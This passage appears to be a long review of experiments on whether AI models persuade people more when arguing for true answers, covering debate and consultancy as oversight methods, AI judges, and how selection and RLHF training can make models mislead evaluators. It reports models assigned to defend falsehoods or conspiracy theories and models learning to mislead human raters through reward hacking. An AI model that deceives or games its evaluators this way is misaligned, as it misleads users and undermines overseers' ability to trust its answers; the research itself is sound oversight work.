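When an experiment uses an AI system's real mistakes, the right and wrong answers usually belong to different questions, so people may reject more of the wrong ones for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning a model to argue for the true or the false answer to a question, then recording how often people come to agree with that answer. The truth advantage is the success rate for true answers minus the success rate for false ones. If it is zero, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a judge who is persuaded learns nothing about whether the answer is true.

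### Doubtful and confident listeners

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and each had two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. Students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right.

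In the first experiment, 123 students answered all 30 questions, said how confident they were, and then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", GPT-4.5. For the last discussion, the researchers randomly picked a question the student had got right or one they had got wrong, and told the model to argue for the other answer. Students gave in 76% of the time when the model argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had predicted that the model would be more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

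The researchers had chosen the questions on which students felt least sure. To see whether prior knowledge mattered, they later pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the person, drawn from all four experiments. In this analysis, which they had not planned, the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. The last two rows of the table come from the fourth experiment, in which people were about 90% confident on average.

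| Who was arguing, and with whom | Success for true answers | Success for false answers | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the answer is true, from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with students who were unsure | 76% | 82% | 0.93 | 48% |
| Both models, with people 50% confident (estimate) | 83% | 82% | 1.01 | 50% |
| Both models, with people 90% confident (estimate) | 77% | 60% | 1.28 | 56% |
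| GPT-5, with confident people | 78% | 63% | 1.24 | 55% |
| Another participant, with confident people | 65% | 33% | 1.97 | 66% |

Most of the change came from people who had been right. As their confidence rose, they became much harder to talk out of the correct answer, presumably because they knew something that contradicted the model's argument. Confidence made less difference to people who had been wrong.

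This gives little protection to someone who consults a chatbot because she doesn't know the answer. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those were wrong. People who rated their own expertise highly were no harder to persuade, though people whose questionnaire answers showed that they like thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade.

### The chance to reply

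In the third experiment, some students had no conversation and saw only a message stating which answer was correct. During the first four questions, among students who never learned whether they were right, GPT-4.5 persuaded people 81% of the time for true answers and 48% for false ones. The message alone persuaded them 25% of the time for true answers and 32% for false ones. True answers were no more persuasive when merely stated, so their advantage seems to have come from the discussion. But each student heard either only true claims or only false ones, and on the first question, before the adviser had a track record, GPT-4.5's rates were closer, at 65% for true answers and 59% for false ones.

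A discussion can help because a model arguing for a false answer sometimes concedes. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, models conceded in 8% of conversations about false answers and in one of 1,467 about true ones. Without the concessions, the overall truth advantage in the pooled data just misses statistical significance, but the effect of confidence remains.

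GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never conceded. The researchers had dropped the questions that caused most of the earlier concessions, but they also think GPT-5 is better at following instructions. If so, users of newer models will see fewer concessions.

People may be worse at judging an AI system's claims when they can't reply to it. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people judged trivia statements or news headlines with the help of an AI system. Some saw only the system's verdict of true or false, and others also read an explanation. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did.

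### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all five discussions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were ordinary people recruited online, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar result against elite debaters, including four world champions.

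Human advisers were about twice as successful in the last discussion when they argued for the truth. GPT-5 gained less from arguing for the truth, and its gain narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that truth helps people more than it helps models.

Truth might plausibly make an AI more persuasive, since people seem to be bad at defending something they believe is false. When human advisers had to argue against their own answer, they succeeded 74% of the time for true answers and only 26% for false ones. When they argued for their own answer, the rates were 56% and 43%. These results support Goldman's suggestion that a novice can infer what a speaker knows from how well the speaker argues, at least when the speaker is a person not trained to argue either side.

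The human advisers, though, made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a true answer, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a listener that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A judge who rejected every answer defended with a bad argument would have rejected many correct ones.

### Learning whom to trust

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn from an adviser's record. In the first experiment, students found out the correct answer after each discussion. A model that had been right four times won the fifth discussion 95% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that had been wrong four times. In the second experiment, students did not find out the correct answers, and the two models won 90% and 89% of the time.

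The third experiment used a harder test. In the last discussion, the model always argued against the correct answer that the student was most confident about. With feedback, a model that had been right until then talked 67% of students out of the correct answer, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Since both models were now arguing for a falsehood, the comparison measures how much students had learned to distrust the model, not whether falsehoods persuade better than truths.

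Students without feedback had accepted fewer of the false claims in the earlier discussions, which shows that they had noticed some of the errors. But they did not become more sceptical of the adviser that made them. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure that the adviser was wrong. A track record is useful only to someone who can tell which answers were mistakes, and chatbot users often can't.

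Even with feedback, students could not tell why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, some students had an adviser that was instructed to mislead them and had always been wrong in the earlier discussions. On average, they rated the idea that it had made errors 5.7 out of 7 and the idea that someone had instructed it to mislead them 5.9. The reason matters to a user because an adviser that is merely ignorant of physics may still be reliable about history.

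### What people would have answered anyway

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that truth makes an AI much more persuasive. The researchers paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some took it alone, and others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong.

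But people who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, so many would have chosen the right answer without help. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. The agreement rates instead imply a gain of about 18 points and a loss of about 16. On either calculation, arguing for wrong answers lowered accuracy about as much as arguing for right answers raised it.

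Claude's truthful arguments had a larger effect than its false ones as a share of the people it could have moved, though not in percentage points. About 30% of answers would have been wrong without Claude, and a gain of 12.2 points corrects roughly two fifths of them. A loss of 15.1 points spoils only about a fifth of the answers that would have been right. These shares are closer to what Jones and colleagues measured, because their model always contradicted the person in the last discussion. The two studies therefore agree more closely than their headline figures do. People who know something about a question resist false arguments, but a persuasive model can still do as much harm as good when most people start out right.

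The quiz also shows how persuasion can make agreement less informative, because Claude's arguments weakened the link between what people chose and what they knew. People who took the quiz alone chose a given answer 70.2% of the time if it was right and 29.8% of the time if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 2.4. For answers that a persuader defended, the ratio was 1.9 after a conversation with Claude and 2.4 after one with a human.

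Liu and colleagues found that people became more careful as the quiz went on. Agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while agreement with its right answers did not reliably fall. The quiz takers may have been more alert than Jones and colleagues' students because they were paid for correct answers and the students were not.

### Conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories, a topic on which false claims are often more interesting than true ones. On a general-knowledge question, by contrast, most people have no reason to want either answer to be true. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In the GPT-4o experiments, an automated fact-check rated 91% of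 the theories false, so a model that argued against one was nearly always arguing for the truth. The January version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered the three experiments with GPT-4o.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points out of 100) | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
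| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two rows, the difference between the columns could easily be due to chance. Everyone in the study was unsure about the theory at the start, so this fits the finding that truth gives little advantage with doubtful listeners. Although the averages were similar, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory in the first experiment moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. People also rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, so their impression of an argument's quality was a poor guide to whether it was true.

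A rule against inaccurate claims created a clear truth advantage, partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the rule, but it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Someone could therefore have confirmed that every statement was true and still reached a false conclusion. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even without the rule, and belief fell by 14 points among people it was told to convince.

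After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and had another model rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, one participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then ended at 10%. Few chatbot users would get an immediate correction and an admission that the AI had given them false information.

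In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to publish it. After arguments against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. The share who would publish a supporting post rose by about 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, an increase that could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public. If so, a false argument may change what people privately believe without making them confident enough to repeat it.

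### More facts and less accuracy

Because political opinions often have no correct answer, a study of political persuasion can't compare true positions with false ones, but it can measure whether more persuasive models make more false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities measured this with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. They had 19 models argue for positions on 707 issues and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims.

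Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. They moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, and appealing to the person's moral values worked worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

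The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose among at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 had larger effects, making it 3.5 points more persuasive and lowering the share of accurate claims by 12.5 points. When the researchers told the later version to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

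The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it persuaded people no better. That test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the number of claims, whether or not they were true. A model pushed to make many claims may run out of accurate ones.

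### Arguing a side and giving an answer

In all these experiments, researchers told the model which side to take. Ordinary chatbot mistakes arise in attempts to answer correctly, and they may be harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol's argument about the exploding shell, for example, used a sound principle but left out one assumption. By contrast, it is hard to defend the claim that a starter that doubles every day reaches half its final size on day 5 of 10. Experiments with assigned falsehoods may therefore overstate how much truth helps an AI persuade people in everyday use.

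The experiments could also have the opposite bias. The researchers told models to be as persuasive as possible and often allowed them to lie. A model that is just answering a question may express doubt or mention a difficulty, which a careful reader can use to judge the answer.

The truth advantage may also reflect models arguing better for answers they already favour. When Jones and colleagues told a model to defend the true answer, that was usually the answer it would have given anyway. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. Human advisers defended true answers at least as well when they had first got the question wrong, so the advantage for people seems to come from the truth of the answer, not from their prior belief in it. If models argue best for whatever they already favour, a wrong answer that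 the model believes will get the same boost as a correct one.

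## Experiments in which AI systems argue opposite sides

In the experiments on truth and persuasion, a model defended one answer and nobody argued for the other. Irving and colleagues had proposed giving the judge a second system that attacks what the first one says. Since 2022, researchers have tried this with real judges, usually comparing it with consultancy, in which a single system defends an assigned answer while the judge questions it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

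Judges in these experiments mostly choose between two answers, one of them correct, so their accuracy converts easily into a likelihood ratio. A judge who is right 80% of the time picks a given answer 80% of the time when it is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong, a ratio of 4. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and a ratio of 1.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

The debaters in early experiments were people. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Neither kind of debate significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

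*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used longer debates and more practised debaters, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only a question about it and two possible answers. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be exact quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were real. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

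A scoring rule gave judges a reason to report their uncertainty honestly. A judge who assigned the correct answer a probability of 80% lost about 0.3 points, one who assigned it 20% lost 2.3, and judges lost another 0.05 for each extra round. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which a better consultant would do more often. Michael and colleagues therefore expected debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as the arguers became more skilled. When they replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from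 2023, debate and consultancy worked equally well. They suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to appear.

### What happens when debaters become more persuasive

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear benefit from AI debaters on similar questions. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, argued both sides for three rounds, and a program again marked which quotations were real.

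| Judge | Accuracy with no help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When people judged, the likelihood ratio of their choice was about 1.5 with no help, 3.5 after consultancy and 7.3 after debate. An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate made up for much of what the other judges lost by not seeing it. Judges could also tell which of their verdicts were more likely to be right. When people read debates without taking part, they were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. Letting people question the debaters did not make the verdicts more accurate.

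Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having one model write up to 16 versions of each argument and another pick the version most likely to convince the judge. This selection did not use the correct answers, so it could have helped the lying side as much as the honest one.

To measure the effect, they gave each debater an Elo rating, the scale used for chess players. If the true side has a lead of D points, it wins with probability

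1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above, 76%. When two copies of one model argue opposite sides, the judge's accuracy is the percentage of debates won by the copy defending the true answer. Across 20 debaters, the more persuasive ones had a larger rating advantage when defending the true answer over the false one, and judges who heard them were right more often.

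In consultancy, more persuasive consultants instead made the judge less accurate, because they gained more when defending wrong answers than when defending correct ones. A consultant that always convinced the judge would leave her with an accuracy of 50%, since it would be defending the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human approval already argue well for correct answers, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. When there is an opponent, the same skill can help the judge, at least if the opponent has good evidence to quote.

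### Why the hidden text matters

The judges knew almost nothing about the stories, so nearly every real quotation gave them new information. A program checked the quotations for them. The experiments therefore show that two opponents will bring out evidence that a single arguer would leave out. They are less informative about whether a judge who has all the evidence can follow a hard argument.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, the side with the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and the judge would have no way to find out. Most difficult questions do not have a text that settles them. Someone reading GPT-5.6 Sol's argument about the exploding shell already has the whole problem, and could not learn from any quotation that the fragments might land at different times.

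Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with nine sets of questions. Some sets were about an article that the judge could not see, and others were about mathematics, logic, science or pictures, with nothing hidden. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four AI models acted as judges. Debate gave better results than consultancy throughout. When the article was hidden, debate also gave better results than having the judge answer unaided, except with the weakest judge. Letting the judge read the article worked better still.

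Debate did little to help judges with the text questions when nothing was hidden from them. GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. The weakest judge, a small open model named Gemma, did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Longer debates did not help, and telling the judge to reason step by step tended to lower its accuracy. The true side still had an advantage, but this advantage did not clearly grow as the debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues' most striking result may therefore not apply far beyond stories hidden from the judge.

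Models may be poor judges partly because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, their developers train them mostly to answer questions, not to weigh two speakers against each other. Human judges might have done better on the same debates.

### A consultant that chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also studied consultancies in which the model defended the answer it would have given anyway, which is much closer to ordinary chatbot use than defending an assigned answer. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model's choice was correct 84% of the time. The judges were about equally convinced whether the model was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

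Judges rejected wrong answers less often when the model had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model makes mistakes mainly on hard questions, where the judge also has trouble seeing them. This supports the worry that experiments with assigned wrong answers overstate how much the truth helps an AI persuade people.

Adding an opponent made the judges more sceptical. They caught many more of the model's wrong answers but rejected somewhat more of its correct ones. Whether this improves their accuracy depends on how often the model is right. A model that is right 84% of the time gives more than five correct answers for every wrong one. If debate leads the judges to reject an extra 2% of the correct answers, they have to catch more than an extra 10% of the wrong ones for their accuracy to rise.

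### People who start with the wrong answer

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The judges were again human, and nothing was hidden from them. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and "mirror" molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns per side, and each person read only one debate or held one consultancy.

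One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and then given up. The debater arguing for the ban opened by pointing out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other debater, writing at the same time, argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Readers who remember Concorde can settle this themselves, but those who have never heard of it have to decide which debater is making things up.

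About half the people began with a false belief about the general topic. Among the 92 who answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two groups started at different levels of accuracy, so it helps to look separately at people who were right at first and people who were wrong.

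| | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned | Average confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | 58 to 68 |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 | 57 to 73 |

People who talked to a consultant were about as likely to give up a correct answer as a wrong one, yet their confidence rose more than it did for people in the debate condition. After a debate, people were about three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a correct one. This fits the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

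The final accuracy was still low. With 92 people, a result of 57.6% has a rough 95% confidence interval from 47% to 68%, so that group's result alone does not show that people do better than chance after a debate. Two other groups also read a debate and then discussed it. Across all three groups, which had more than 300 people, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is reliably better than chance. But that accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4, far below the 7.3 in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In the first group, people who started with a false view of the topic improved most, from 20% to 44%, but their accuracy was still below chance.

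Accuracy improved when the researchers combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to those who felt more confident. The combined verdicts were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% before the debate. Discussing the debate with each other made people more confident but did not improve accuracy further.

### AI judges

The same researchers gave the debates to AI judges. This matters because developers use models to evaluate far more answers than people could read. The table shows how accurate six of the judges were when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

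| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the small Gemma model's sharp decline are statistically significant. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the larger models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate. Even so, Sonnet 4's decline suggests that a debate can lead a judge to abandon an answer it knows.

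To imitate people with mistaken views, the researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate moved Sonnet 4 further towards that belief, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers told these judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so judges that kept the false belief may have been following the instruction to play a role.

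Panels of AI judges had the problem that Goldman described with his blind followers. In panels of three copies of Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave up correct answers 26% of the time and wrong ones 18% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas, outvoted judges were more likely to give up wrong answers than correct ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model.

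AI judges are also easily swayed by a single explanation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adding a plain justification to wrong answers about images cut the share that 14 AI judges rejected from 42% to 30%. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, and they did not become clearly better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

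### Critics, and judges who check them

These mixed results leave open when an opponent helps an AI judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest an answer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and hid nothing from the judge. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree, so neither copy had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

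They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's F1 score on correct solutions and its F1 score on wrong ones by averaging the two. Each F1 score combines the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identified with how often it was right when it gave that verdict. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is 41% because its F1 score on wrong solutions is zero.

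The last two columns of the table show how often the judge had worked through the solution itself, based on a review of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B, programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
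| gpt-oss 120B and 20B, programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B, programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows could be due to chance. In both of those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges also checked the solution less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say that the judges summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony when they should have checked it as a claim. This is close to Goldman's distinction between direct and indirect reasons. A judge can test a criticism such as "this program fails when the list is empty", but if it only notes that the critic disagrees, it learns only which answer one more speaker favours.

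Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. This is a better tradeoff than in Kenton and colleagues' open debates, perhaps because the critic did not have to attack a solution it judged correct. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same improvement on the programming problems, so the benefit came from the criticism rather than the extra text.

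Chatbot users can try a version of these experiments with little effort. They can give an answer to another capable system, ask it once for the most serious error it can find, and then check for themselves whether the error is real.

The explanation is still tentative because the experiment included only five pairs of models. Three pairs had both the critic's advantage and the judge's checking, and the other two had neither, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. The size of the benefit also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

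In the successful pairs, the judges' scores were within about 3 points of the critic's, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well, on average, as judging the debate. The reason to keep a judge is that a critic might be dishonest, but no critic in this experiment had a reason to be dishonest.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

If models argued noticeably better for answers they believed, a judge could learn something about a model's beliefs from the quality of its arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models do this, using moral dilemmas and disputed questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. These questions had no correct answer, so a difference in persuasiveness could not come from the truth of the claim.

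In one study, researchers asked four models each of 300 questions five times, and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording. The models then debated each other, defending both sides of each question in turn, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended the view they had expressed beforehand, and they also did better as consultants when they argued for it.

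Carro and colleagues also gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's view and one against it, without telling it which was which. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The arguments that won debates were therefore not the ones that GPT-5 rated higher when comparing them side by side. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt that the comparison with human psychology holds. A simpler possibility is that a debater with the less popular side has more to explain.

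The popularity of a view could also explain the debate results. When both debaters wrote their turns at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, no matter which models were arguing. Much of the outcome seems to have depended on what the judge already thought. The models also shared many opinions, and they consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise in scenarios where the two conflicted. If the judge shared these opinions, the models would win more often when defending them, even if their arguments were no better. The test would be fairer with human judges, or with AI judges whose opinions the researchers had measured.

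Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to the model as someone who disagreed with it, then let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour, but rarely did so without a description of the judge. A chatbot that has picked up its user's opinion may likewise defend that opinion fluently, and the user cannot tell from the argument alone that the chatbot would have said something else to another person.

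### Letting the two sides agree

Debaters have to keep defending their answer even after seeing a good reason to give it up. Jiang, Chen and colleagues removed this requirement in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July 2026. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each names the crux, the premise or step on which they differ, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have had five turns. A weaker model then reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

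The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and the Chinese open models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking with each other. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one model in the pair had initially answered correctly. The figures are averages over both pairs and two weak judges.

| How the judge reached an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
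| After reading two independent explanations | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did badly here. The judge had to choose between two candidate answers, one of them correct, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Judges did better when they read two separate explanations than when they watched the same models attack each other. Weak judges apparently could not follow the attacks, and with GPT-4 as a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

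The benefit of disagreement resolution did not come from the judge. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini, one of the two judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. More than a third of its final answers were wrong. The models were about as confident when they settled on a wrong answer as when they settled on the correct one, so their confidence could not be used to spot the errors.

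A judge who knew the two models' track records could have ignored the arguments and done about as well by always choosing the better model's initial answer. On these questions, the better model of each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, compared with 62.1% after disagreement resolution. For GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, discussion improved on the better model (67.6% against 64.9%). For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it did worse (56.5% against 64.4%) because Claude was sometimes persuaded to give up a correct answer.

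Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly trying to find the correct answer. If one model were instead trying to get a wrong answer accepted, it would only have to persuade the other model, because the judge would almost certainly accept an answer they agreed on. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for cases in which the judge cannot assume that the models are honest.

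## What training for approval or for checkability does to explanations

A judge who falls for a bad argument in a debate gets one question wrong, but during training the same mistake can spread to later answers, because developers adjust the model to write more of whatever the judge approved. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but the debaters in the experiments on AI judges had already finished training. Other researchers have studied what training does to explanations, and whether developers can train a model to be easy to check instead of merely convincing.

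### How selection weakens the evidence

Suppose an explanation convinces a judge 60% of the time when the answer is correct and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 3, so being convinced raises a 50% prior to 75%. Suppose instead that the model settles on an answer, writes four explanations for it and shows the judge only the one she would find most convincing. If her reactions to the four are independent, at least one will convince her 97% of the time when the answer is correct (1 − 0.4⁴) and 59% of the time when it is wrong (1 − 0.8⁴). The ratio falls to 1.65, and being convinced raises the same prior to only 62%. With 16 explanations to choose from, the ratio is 1.03, because nearly every answer, correct or wrong, has at least one explanation that convinces her, even though her standards haven't changed.

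Training usually lets the model change its answers as well, which can improve them. Suppose half of the candidate answers are correct, the judge reacts to them at the same rates, and the model is trained towards the candidate she likes best. Suppose also that one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong answer with a trick, such as an invented statistic, that convinces her more than anything else does.

| Candidates to choose from | Judge convinced | Chosen answers that are correct | Likelihood ratio |
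|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 87% | 69% | 1.3 |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 74% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | practically always | 28% | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | practically always | 0.5% | 1.0 |

A little selection helps, because a convincing candidate is correct more often than not. By 16 candidates, the judge learns nothing from being convinced, but she can start with a higher prior because her judgement was already used to choose the answer. Stronger selection favours answers that use the trick, and then nearly every selected answer is wrong. The judge can't tell this from her own verdicts, because she is as convinced in the last row as in the third.

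Real training changes a model gradually rather than choosing among finished answers, but it pushes in the same direction. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high training score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models trained on human approval mislead people. They trained small models on two tasks using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for this kind of training, and had people judge the models' answers before and after.

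In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

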